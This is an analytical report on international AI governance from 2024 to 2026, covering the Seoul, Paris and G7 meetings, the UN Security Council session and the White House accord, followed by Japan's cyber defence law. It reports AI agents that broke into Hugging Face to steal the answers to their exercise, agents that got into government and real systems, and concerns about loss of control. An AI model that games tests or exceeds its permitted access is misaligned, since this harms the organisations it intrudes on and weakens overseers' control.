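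France's claim that company signatures were a first is true only in a narrow sense. Sixteen companies had signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, as Computer Weekly reported, and the Paris Call cites those commitments. Fewer companies signed the Paris Call, and some of the most important Seoul signatories, Google, Meta and xAI, did not. The Seoul signatories also went further than anything in the Paris text by agreeing to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

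The new Paris Call may be the first single text on frontier models signed by both heads of government and heads of AI companies. It has a close precedent in Macron's 2018 Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which both states and technology companies supported. The new call also goes beyond the Seoul commitments by including duties for governments as well as companies, most importantly the duty to whistleblowers.

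Officials in Ottawa said on the day that they were updating the list of signatories as new endorsements arrived. Libnanews reports that Britain wants to take work on AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The common technical standards in the first commitment would be an obvious starting point for that work, but Britain would then be asking other governments, including the United States and China, to build on a declaration it had probably not signed itself.

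## The Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025

Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was far larger than the November 2026 meeting that Takaichi joined and had different priorities, dealing mostly with investment, access to AI and the environment. Britain had started this series of summits because of the risks of advanced AI, and many people who worked on those risks felt that the Paris summit had dropped the subject.

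### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It limited the meeting to at most 100 people representing 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The governments there, including those of the United States, China and Japan, signed a declaration that named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control" as sources of substantial risk, as Transformer's *Leaked* (2025) noted. Takaichi's speech named the same two dangers three years later.

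South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of the European Union and ten countries, including Japan, agreed to a general declaration, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*. Ministers from 27 nations went further and agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

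The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul included the large American developers, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu.ai. No Japanese company signed. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the time of the French summit. In it, the company had to explain how it had chosen its thresholds for intolerable risk. It also had to check how close its models came to those thresholds before release and, where appropriate, during training. The promise to hold back a model that crossed a threshold applied only if safeguards could not bring the remaining risk back below it.

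Suppose a company decides that no criminal should be able to use its model to take over a well-defended network, and tests show that its newest model is capable of this. The company may still release the model if its filters reliably stop such use, but has to hold it back if testers keep getting past them.

The weakness is that the company makes almost all of these judgements itself. It takes advice on thresholds from its home government only "as appropriate", and it may withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. It can also change its approach, as long as it publishes its reasons. Compliance was also patchy. By March 2025 four more companies had joined, but only twelve companies had published a policy of this kind, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight of the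 20 signatories had not done so a month after the deadline.

### The summit and its statement

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit, held at the Grand Palais. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries attended, including several dozen heads of state, and there were around 100 side events, according to CSIS. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet compared France's ambitions for the event with the UN's climate conferences.

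Macron also used the summit to promote France as a place to build AI. He announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments over the next few years, and said French nuclear power stations could supply the electricity that data centres need.

On 11 February the Élysée released the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The signatories' priorities included wider access to AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, good effects on jobs, and sustainability. Nine countries, among them France, India, Germany, Kenya and Chile, founded a platform to support public-interest AI with shared data, models and training, according to Digital Watch (2025). The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, which the International Energy Agency planned to launch on 10 April, as Climate Action reported. A network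 of other observatories would study AI's effects on work.

The statement contains very little about security. Only one of its six numbered paragraphs is about safety. In it, the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments that came out of them. They promise to continue work on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity" (roughly, disinformation). Elsewhere, "safe" and "secure" appear in lists of desirable qualities, next to "ethical" and "inclusive". The statement contains nothing on cyberattacks, loss of control, the testing of models or the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. A note at the top limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

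The French organisers had warning that this would disappoint people. In the week before the summit, Transformer published a leaked draft dated 30 January, along with experts' complaints that it ignored the main risks. The safety paragraph in the final statement is identical to the one in the draft.

Reports of the number of signatories differ. CSIS gives 61 countries and regional blocs, Climate Action gives 63, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. The official list published by the Prime Minister of Canada has 60 entries, made up of 58 states, including Japan and China, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The counts differ partly because sources disagree on who counts as a signatory. Digital Watch's version has 73 entries because it adds international organisations, research institutes, civil society groups and one AI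 company, Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

CSIS reported that the American delegation disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", according to TVC News. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* (2025) reported that he also warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

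Britain's stated objection was almost the reverse. A government spokesperson said that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security. Many people suspected that London was simply following Washington, which the minister Alex Norris denied, according to eWeek. The suspicion had some basis, since Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, had told Transformer before the summit that Britain should strongly consider staying out if the Americans did. But the official reason also fits what the government did within days of the summit, when it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute.

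The Paris Call is mostly about the security questions that Britain found lacking in the 2025 text, so that objection cannot explain why Britain is missing from the Canadian list of the Call's signatories.

### The dispute over the summit

Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS. Campos and Touzet criticised the organisers for sidelining the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 scientists, coordinated by Bengio, had published a week before the summit. They also complained that the programme had no session in which companies would account for the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul. The summit was the deadline for those frameworks, so a public session would have shown which companies had missed it.

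The organisers seem to have chosen this emphasis deliberately. Transformer reported that banners in the main hall advertised "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

The best argument for the summit is its breadth. Bletchley's declaration had 29 signatories and Seoul's had 11, but the Paris signatories include countries that had signed neither, such as Senegal, Cambodia and Uruguay. For governments that will mostly use AI built elsewhere, access and cost are pressing, and a summit confined to the dangers of frontier models offers them little. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the public-interest platform "promising", though he also wanted stronger action on systemic risks. The education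 company DeepLearning.AI was more enthusiastic. In *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* (2025), it welcomed the declining influence of "doomsayers" and officials' turn to immediate concerns, including growth, misuse and bias.

Defenders can also point to China's signature, which matters because no worldwide arrangement on advanced AI would work well without China. But China had already signed the Bletchley declaration, which was about risk, so its signature in Paris shows mainly that Beijing would join a statement that required almost nothing of it.

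Work on safety continued alongside the main summit. Some side events dealt with loss of control, and the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a discussion in which experts compared AI with the early nuclear industry and agreed that a threshold is useful when someone can measure whether a model has crossed it. But the participants could not commit any government to action.

The critics look right in hindsight about the main omission. When models from four developers got into real systems in the summer of 2026, governments still had no shared thresholds for severe risk. Such thresholds might have made developers decide in advance how securely to isolate a model with strong hacking skills, though they would not have prevented the configuration error in Anthropic's tests.

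### How the text of November 2026 differs

| | Paris statement, February 2025 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Access, innovation, jobs, sustainability and governance | Testing and control of frontier models |
| States that signed | 58, including Japan and China | Six, on the Canadian list |
| AI companies that signed | None on the official list; Hugging Face on a longer one | Ten |
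| Most concrete parts | A public-interest platform and an energy observatory | A public repository of test findings and channels for whistleblowers |

Five of the six states that signed the Paris Call had also signed the 2025 statement; Bahrain had not. India, France's partner in 2025, did not sign the Call, nor did Germany or China. Macron secured duties for developers in the new text, but most of the governments that had signed in 2025 did not sign it.

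Some of this loss was probably unavoidable, because a government can sign a general statement on inclusive AI without changing anything it does. But the 2025 statement was specific in places. It named an organisation to run the energy observatory, and the platform had identifiable founders, whereas the Paris Call's signatories assigned nobody to build their repository.

The role of companies changed even more. The leading developers signed the same document as the governments in 2026, whereas in 2025 they came to Paris mainly to show products and talk about innovation, and the governments' statement placed no duties on them.

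French officials attribute the new emphasis to the speed of AI's progress and to the events of the summer. In his post of 9 November, which Stanciuc reproduced, Macron wrote that AI was advancing very fast and that its real risks to collective security were already evident. His foreign minister, Barrot, gave a fuller explanation in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article on why France had taken the subject to the UN Security Council. He wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused particularly serious accidents despite both companies' promises to make their models more secure. He added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every incident. France also had a direct interest because Hugging Face is, in Barrot's description, a Franco-American platform.

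The summer's incidents added a concrete security case, but they cannot fully explain Macron's change of tone, which began before they happened. On 17 June, about three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he called for stronger international regulation and said that nobody could ignore AI's effect on democracies any longer, according to DPA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026). He had also supported rules at the 2025 summit, where he said, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," as eWeek reported.

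By October, Macron was treating AI as a matter of national defence. On 14 October he devoted an entire defence council, a closed meeting of senior ministers and military chiefs, to it (Loupia, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*). French legislation was moving more slowly, and the National Assembly had still not debated in full session the bill that would impose the EU's newer cybersecurity duties on French companies, almost two years after the EU's deadline.

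### India's summit and the next hosts

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. There the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva would host the 2027 summit, with an emphasis on international law and fundamental rights, according to the Swiss government's *President Parmelin meets Indian Prime Minister Modi in New Delhi* (2026). Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027. The United Arab Emirates will co-chair the Geneva summit and host the 2028 one, according to Startup Scene's *UAE to Co-Chair 2027 AI Summit With Switzerland & Host 2028 Edition* (2026). Because the 2027 and 2028 summits already have hosts, the early summit that Takaichi wants for Japan would probably have to be a separate event.

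## G7, United Nations and US steps on advanced AI, June to October 2026

No AI summit was due between February 2026 and June 2027, so France used its 2026 G7 presidency and its September presidency of the UN Security Council to put frontier models on both agendas. Meanwhile, the United States made its own arrangement with its largest AI companies. By November, Macron could draw on two rounds of G7 talks and a UN debate, but several of the most important developers had already made promises in Washington.

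### The lunch at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June. On the last day they held a working lunch of about 110 minutes with the heads of AI companies, titled "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption". The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan lists 12 companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Salesforce, Synthesia and "Salvum AI". "Salvum AI" is probably a misspelling of India's Sarvam AI, since Sarvam's Pratyush Kumar was on the advance guest list that Quartz (2026) published.

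G7 leaders had held a formal summit session with business figures only once before, when Nicolas Sarkozy invited internet executives to Deauville in 2011, according to Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026). At Evian, Trump sat between Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Macron between Amodei and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. Axios' *New global order* (2026) exaggerated in taking the seating as a sign that AI companies had become "the equivalent of nation-states", since none of the executives can pass a law and every leader at the table could restrict their products. But the leaders did depend on the executives for information, because a developer learns what a new model can do before any government does.

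Eight of the 12 companies at the Evian lunch signed the Paris Call in November, including Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia, which are not on the French list of participants in the November meeting. French officials probably approached the Evian guests first and then added Microsoft and Hugging Face. Google DeepMind and Meta were also at the lunch, so their absence from the Paris Call is unlikely to be an oversight.

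The lunch's results are less clear. The Japanese foreign ministry's summary records Takaichi's remarks but no joint decision. The G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks G7 leaders' promises, found that digital subjects made up 47 per cent of the commitments in the leaders' declarations in 2025 and a smaller share at Evian. It still judged the Evian commitments more substantial and pointed to the session with the AI executives, which was new but did not commit anyone to anything.

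Takaichi spoke mostly about growth. She promised public and private investment in "vertical" AI, which is built for one industry, and "physical" AI, which controls machines such as robots. She thought Japan could do well in both because its manufacturers have good data and long experience. She said Japan would also work with other countries and technology companies towards hosting an AI summit. She closed by stressing that AI development must take account of risks to children.

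Takaichi told the other leaders that it was important to deal with the "serious risks posed by frontier AI" as well as its opportunities. She gave the example of cybersecurity for critical infrastructure such as finance, telecommunications and electricity. The ministry's summary does not mention loss of control, although "serious risks" could include it. She spoke before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

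### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

The summer's incidents gave France a reason to take AI to the Security Council, which is responsible for international peace and security, as Barrot says in his October article. He dates the attack on Hugging Face to 9–13 July and writes that the models broke in to steal the answers to their exercise, though METR's investigators had found that this was a lesser aim. Whatever their main aim, the models had acted outside the limits their developers set, and Barrot considered them a real threat for that reason.

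He chaired the meeting in New York on 23 September, during the UN General Assembly's annual gathering of world leaders. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements at that year's Assembly, whereas five delegations had raised it four years earlier. On the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

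Four people from outside government briefed the ministers. Bengio spoke as co-chair of a scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly created in 2025. Altman attended in person, while Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, joined by video.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes proposals from Bengio, Altman and Amodei that overlapped a good deal. Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report them. Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, quick reporting and classification of incidents, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts could warn one another. Amodei also wanted common tests and a notification system. In addition, he proposed that countries make narrow agreements that all could support,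 such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and have ways to verify one another's commitments.

Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, proposed making it mandatory to share full agent traces. A trace records everything an agent does during a task, including the commands it runs and the results it gets back. Other companies could have used the traces from July to look for the same behaviour in their own systems. Delangue also warned against science-fiction imagery and argued for more open-source AI, so that defenders do not have weaker tools than attackers.

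Almost seven weeks later, the Paris Call included most of the proposals on standards and alerts, in weaker wording. Its commitments do not include Amodei's ban and verification or Delangue's compulsory sharing of traces, which were more demanding.

Altman had also told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe, a stricter rule than any in the Paris Call. But ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the week since their leaders first called for a slower pace. Both companies may have been satisfied with their evidence, so the releases don't prove that either broke its word. However, governments had to take that evidence largely on trust, which the executives themselves said should not continue.

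### What the governments wanted

On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He called such oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026). In the Council the next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or restrict it through new global bodies. He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology.

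China was more open to international rules but suspicious of who would write them. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that Beijing does not oppose oversight within a UN framework. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology, and ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quoted him warning against "a petty us-vs.-them clique". He also promoted open-source models, which Chinese developers often release. The G7 resembles the sort of group he criticised, so China was unlikely to adopt a text that grew out of G7 talks, even if it agreed with the contents.

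France called for the most extensive measures. Barrot urged governments to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting. He compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age, when governments had to regulate a new technology to gain its benefits and avoid the worst outcomes. The comparison is limited because nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and large industrial plants, whereas anyone can copy model weights onto a few drives.

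Britain sided with France. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the company heads that the world could not leave it to them to prevent disaster, and announced that Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI but said each state should decide its own controls, a position closer to that of the United States than to that of France.

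The meeting does not seem to have had any formal result, as Xinhua's two accounts describe speeches but no resolution or joint statement. A binding resolution would have needed at least the tacit consent of the United States, which has a veto. Barrot describes the meeting as the first stage of an international regulatory effort that will take time but is "irreversible". Given the American position, it is easier to accept that the effort will take time than that it is irreversible.

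The Center on International Cooperation reports that the United States and China reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents in the same period. The two governments compete hard over AI, but they evidently agreed that each has an interest in hearing about accidents, without accepting any wider system of rules.

The Paris Call cites the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" alongside the Council meeting, but it is not clear who wrote this appeal, when it appeared, what it demands or who signed it. Neither of Xinhua's accounts of the Council meeting mentions it. The Center on International Cooperation describes coalitions of like-minded states as one of the developments of the UN week, so the appeal may have come from one of them, but its title alone does not establish that. Until it is known who wrote the appeal, its citation in the Paris Call is little evidence of how much support for stricter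 control existed before November.

### The White House accord of 29 September

Six days after the Council meeting, Trump signed an AI safety accord with the heads of large American companies at the White House. Its name uses the term "Super Intelligence", which the administration adopted for all AI that day. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists the executives present as Amodei, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Some reports list xAI instead of SpaceX, because SpaceX has owned xAI since February.

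The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). These appear to be internal controls, internal audits, external audits and supervision by the board of directors. For example, a developer might require its engineers to cut agents off from the internet before testing their hacking skills. A separate internal team would check that the engineers had done so, an outside auditor would examine the work of both groups, and the directors would receive the findings. Such a system might have caught the configuration error that left Anthropic's models connected to the internet during the summer.

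An audit of this kind checks whether a company follows its own procedures, while an independent evaluator such as the British AISI tests what the model can do. A company could therefore pass an audit with a model able to take over a well-defended network, as long as it had followed its own rules for handling such a model. How much the accord achieves depends on what those rules require.

The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). Euronews called it a "moral" agreement on self-policing and linked it to growing pressure from the public and politicians (*Les géants de l'IA signent à la Maison-Blanche un accord "moral" d'autocontrôle*, 2026). The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine.

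The American accord's main advantage over the Paris Call is that it includes all four developers whose models had reached real systems over the summer, while the Paris Call includes only two. Google, Meta and SpaceX signed only the American accord, in Washington, while Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. But no foreign government is a party to the accord and, as far as the published summaries show, it has no channel for warning people in other countries, so a Japanese bank that an American company's agent had entered would gain nothing directly from it.

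### The accord and American signatures abroad

The American refusal to sign international texts predates the accord. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February, Kratsios spoke of "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Washington also preferred voluntary arrangements at home before September. Around the start of June, Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a voluntary clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software vulnerabilities, CGTN (2026) reported. The Treasury's role in that work may be why Bessent represented the United States at Macron's meeting in November.

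The accord gave Washington an alternative to signing a declaration on frontier models. When another government asks why the United States has not signed one, American officials can answer that the leading companies have already accepted outside audits. Signing the Paris Call as well would have let foreign governments cite a shared text when they criticised American oversight. It would also have committed the administration to a whistleblower channel, which does not appear in the published summaries of the accord.

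The accord arguably also makes it easier for the United States to sign the Paris Call, which lets each country choose the safety standards it recognises. Washington could recognise the controls and audits in the accord, and the companies would then have little new to do. If the White House makes the accord binding, American rules could become stricter than the French text. The obstacle would be political, since Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejects the whole idea of global regulation.

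The United States does support international texts that suit its approach. All G20 members, including China and Russia, have endorsed the Carolina Principles, a non-binding framework that Washington backed. It encourages governments to regulate AI sector by sector, work closely with industry and avoid creating new regulators. G20 leaders were due to adopt it formally in Florida in December. This and the incident deal with China suggest that Washington objects mainly to outside authority over American companies, and much less to international agreements themselves. Britain will have to fit its plan for global safety standards around that framework in 2027.

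### The G7 digital ministers on 20 October

Three weeks after the accord, American officials joined a G7 discussion on the security of frontier models. France's minister for AI and digital affairs chaired the online meeting, which followed up on Evian and on a ministerial meeting in Paris on 29 May. All seven G7 countries, the European Union and the OECD took part. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only to discuss protecting young people online, the meeting's other subject.

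The outcome was a chair's statement, which is the chair's description of the discussion and isn't signed by members. This form made American participation easier, but it also means the statement isn't proof that every member supported every sentence. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published a provisional translation on 21 October, which 春夏冬 described in detail.

The statement divides the risks into two groups. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second is misuse by malicious people to carry out cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The French chair also recognised that the development, deployment and impact of frontier models cross borders, so their risks and opportunities are global.

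The Paris Call uses almost the same words about borders as the G7 chair's October statement, evidently because its French drafters reused their own text. The statement may also be the source of Takaichi's argument on 9 November. Like the statement, which her government had seen 20 days earlier, she paired cyberattacks with loss of control and argued for cooperation because the risks cross borders. Her officials probably consulted it when they prepared remarks for a French-hosted meeting. The statement explains her new emphasis on loss of control at least as well as the summer's incidents do, though those incidents probably influenced the statement.

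The ministers discussed "appropriate measures" that developers could take to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage of a model's development, including before and after release. The statement does not list required measures. The ministers did not discuss a halt to development, which Communist members of Japan's parliament had asked their government to seek internationally.

The statement calls on G7 members to coordinate in identifying and understanding risks and incidents and in sharing information about them, but it is less firm about how they should do this. For the practical work, it points to existing bodies and frameworks, including the international network of government testers, the OECD, standards organisations such as ISO and the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process. Developers and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily. Using existing bodies saves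 the time needed to design a new one, but none of those named was set up to pass on an urgent warning overnight.

The proposal for a high-level group is meant to deal with a related problem. The G7 already has four channels that touch on the security of frontier models:

- a working group on digital affairs and technology
- a working group of national cybersecurity agencies
- a group of cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors
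- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' work

If an AI agent got into payment systems in three member countries at once, financial supervisors might hear of it first, cybersecurity agencies would have to contain it, and digital ministries would know whom to call at the developer. Foreign ministries would deal with the governments affected. The statement concerns serious, fast-moving cases like this, in which a dedicated senior group could bring these officials together.

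The ministers' statement presents the group as one of several possible ways to strengthen coordination and sets no date for a decision. If the group were created, Japan would have to decide who speaks for all four channels, because they fall under different ministries.

Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told the meeting that deeper G7 discussion of frontier models was very important and offered to work with other members and the OECD to assess risks and share information. In the public account of the meeting, he took no position on the high-level group.

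### The four steps compared

Only the White House accord contains promises by named companies. The G7 and UN meetings involved more governments but imposed no requirements on developers.

| | Participants | Legal force | Demands on developers | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evian lunch, 17 June | G7 leaders and 12 companies | None | None on record | Follow-up by G7 digital ministers in October and Macron's meeting in November |
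| Security Council meeting, 23 September | Council members, Bengio and three company heads | None; no resolution reported | Speakers proposed common tests and incident reporting | No formal follow-up; Britain plans to take standards to the G20 in 2027 |
| White House accord, 29 September | US government and six companies | Voluntary | Internal controls, internal and external audits, board oversight | Possible binding regulation, which the White House is considering |
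| G7 digital ministers, 20 October | G7 members, the EU and the OECD | None; chair's statement | Possible risk measures at every stage of development | Decision on a high-level group, with no date |

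## Japan's response to AI-enabled cyberattacks

Japan's preparations for AI-enabled attacks began with its banks in April 2026, 17 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A large wave of attacks in the autumn also reached companies that the spring measures had largely left out, such as retailers and restaurant chains.

### The reaction to Mythos in spring 2026

On 24 April the Financial Services Agency, which regulates Japan's banks, met with the governor of the Bank of Japan, the National Cybersecurity Office, the Tokyo Stock Exchange and the heads of the three largest banks, MUFG, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho. Satsuki Katayama, the minister for finance and financial services, then told reporters that this was "a threat that is already upon us", according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026).

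Katayama thought finance needed special attention because its systems are closely connected and work in real time. An attack on one bank could quickly unsettle markets and weaken confidence in other banks. The three banks told her that they already dealt with attacks every day, partly by patching known flaws. They were worried about more capable attackers and said that a single bank could learn only a limited amount about them. Katayama wanted banks to patch flaws sooner after learning of them.

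Katayama also proposed a working group, which she called a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for the financial sector. Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving a limited number of companies access to its Mythos model. Unlike Glasswing's members, the Japanese banks could not yet use the model. When a reporter asked whether the group would consider restricting AI, Katayama replied that nobody had decided this and that it might not be possible, because future systems could become as freely available as the Linux operating system. She added that such systems might also help defenders.

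The Financial Services Agency's working group first met on 14 May. Okasaka (2026) reported that it had 36 members, received information from the US government and was chaired by Osamu Terai, Mizuho's head of information security. The agency's *Working Group under the Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures* (2026) lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the members, along with Japan's AISI and the companies that build the banks' computer systems. The agency keeps the discussions secret for security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group has sped up patching.

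It is less clear whether any Japanese organisation received Mythos. US Treasury Secretary Bessent met officials of the three banks in Tokyo on 12 May. The next day, Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) cited a person with direct knowledge of the plan. Reuters' *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* (2026), based on a report in the business daily Nikkei, added that the banks would be the first Japanese companies with access. Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* reported only that the American side had signalled it would consider the request favourably.

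The three reports suggest that the US government had a say in whether Japanese banks could use an American company's model to look for flaws in their own systems. All three appeared before any access began, so they do not establish that the banks ever got the model.

Also in May, the National Cybersecurity Office published Project YATA-Shield, a government-wide package of measures. It was named after the Yata no Kagami, a mirror in Japanese legend, because the aim was to see the threat from AI accurately. The health ministry's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起* summarises the package. The Office asked managers of infrastructure companies to treat security as a necessary investment and to patch or contain newly found flaws quickly, according to risk. It asked software makers to search for flaws with high-performance AI before releasing a product, and to get patches to customers promptly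 afterwards. Ministries faced audits of their basic precautions.

Companies faced no penalties for ignoring these requests. The package also promised technical support from Japan's AISI and an extension of the banks' work to other sectors. This order of priorities was reasonable, since a failure at a bank or power company does more damage than one at a shop. But attackers may still target shops, because one with millions of registered customers holds a lot of data worth stealing.

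### What the active cyber defence law allows

Japan passed its active cyber defence law in May 2025, almost a year before Mythos. The law's two acts carry out the 2022 National Security Strategy's goal of raising Japan's cyber defence at least to the level of the leading Western countries. In July 2025 the government turned its cybersecurity centre into the National Cybersecurity Office and put the prime minister in charge of a strategy headquarters that includes every minister, according to the 2026 white paper of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

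The defence is "active" because the government can look for the servers behind an attack and disable them before they cause serious harm. These servers are hard to find because attackers usually take over other people's computers and pass their commands through several of them, so the victim sees only the last machine. The National Cybersecurity Office's guide to the legislation, *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), describes how the law deals with this.

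The government will be able to obtain internet traffic in two ways. An infrastructure company or other user can agree to provide its own traffic, and the government then analyses the traffic arriving from abroad and tells that user about any threats. The government can also have traffic copied from a telecoms company's equipment without users' consent. This second power covers only traffic that enters or leaves Japan, or passes through it between two other countries. A great deal of traffic passes through because most traffic on the trans-Pacific cables connects through Japan.

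The government can use the power without consent only if it has specific grounds for suspicion and shows that other methods would be extremely difficult. An independent commission must approve each request in advance.

A computer then filters the data before any official sees them. It keeps only technical details that appear to be connected with an attack, such as IP addresses, times and commands to machines, and immediately deletes everything else. From an email carrying malicious code, for example, the filter could keep the address of the sending server and the hidden command, but not the subject line or the message. It may also keep email addresses, but officials have to process these addresses so that they do not identify anyone.

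Japan's active cyber defence law gives infrastructure operators two main duties, as the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe explained in *能動的サイバー防御法の全体像と上場会社の実務対応* (2026). They must register the important computers they use and report intrusions into them. These duties apply to organisations that the government has designated as infrastructure operators under a separate economic security law of 2022, in 15 sectors including electricity, water, railways, telecoms and finance. There were 257 designated operators in July 2025, including 48 electricity companies and 64 financial institutions, and there are now 258.

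"Important" here covers only computers whose compromise could stop or weaken the equipment that provides an essential service. Operators must also report certain events that could lead to an intrusion. Reports go to both the ministry responsible for the sector and the prime minister. An operator that fails to report and then ignores an order to do so faces a fine of up to 2 million yen, which is small for a large power company.

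Police officers designated by the head of the National Police Agency may act against a server used in a cyberattack when the need is urgent and the attack would otherwise risk serious harm to life, health or property. They can order the server's administrator to disable it or do so themselves over the network. To do it themselves, they would typically log in through a weakness in the server, look for the attack program, then stop or delete it or lock the attacker out.

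The Self-Defence Forces, Japan's military, have a narrower role. The prime minister can order them to act with the police against a highly organised attack from abroad on important Japanese computers, if the military has skills or information needed for the response. The forces can also protect their own computers and those of the American forces in Japan.

The same commission approves the collection of data and the disabling of servers. The prime minister appoints its chair and four members with the consent of both houses of parliament. If there is no time to get approval, police or soldiers may disable a server first and notify the commission promptly afterwards. This exception does not cover collecting data without consent. The commission inspects how officials handle the data and reports the number of each kind of request and approval to parliament. An official who leaks a database of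 communications data faces up to four years in prison.

The law is taking effect in stages. The start dates for reports and communications data come from *首相、サイバー対処能力強化法の改正検討を指示 被害報告は「数時間」目標、緊急対策は4本柱* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The guide gives the same start date for the powers to disable servers as for the reporting duties.

| Part of the law | Who uses it or must comply | Approval by the commission | Start |
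|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and incident reports | 258 infrastructure operators | Not needed | 1 October 2026 |
| Communications data | The government | Needed unless the user agrees to provide the data | Planned for 22 November 2027 |
| Disabling servers | Designated police; the military in some cases | Needed, except in urgent cases | 1 October 2026 |

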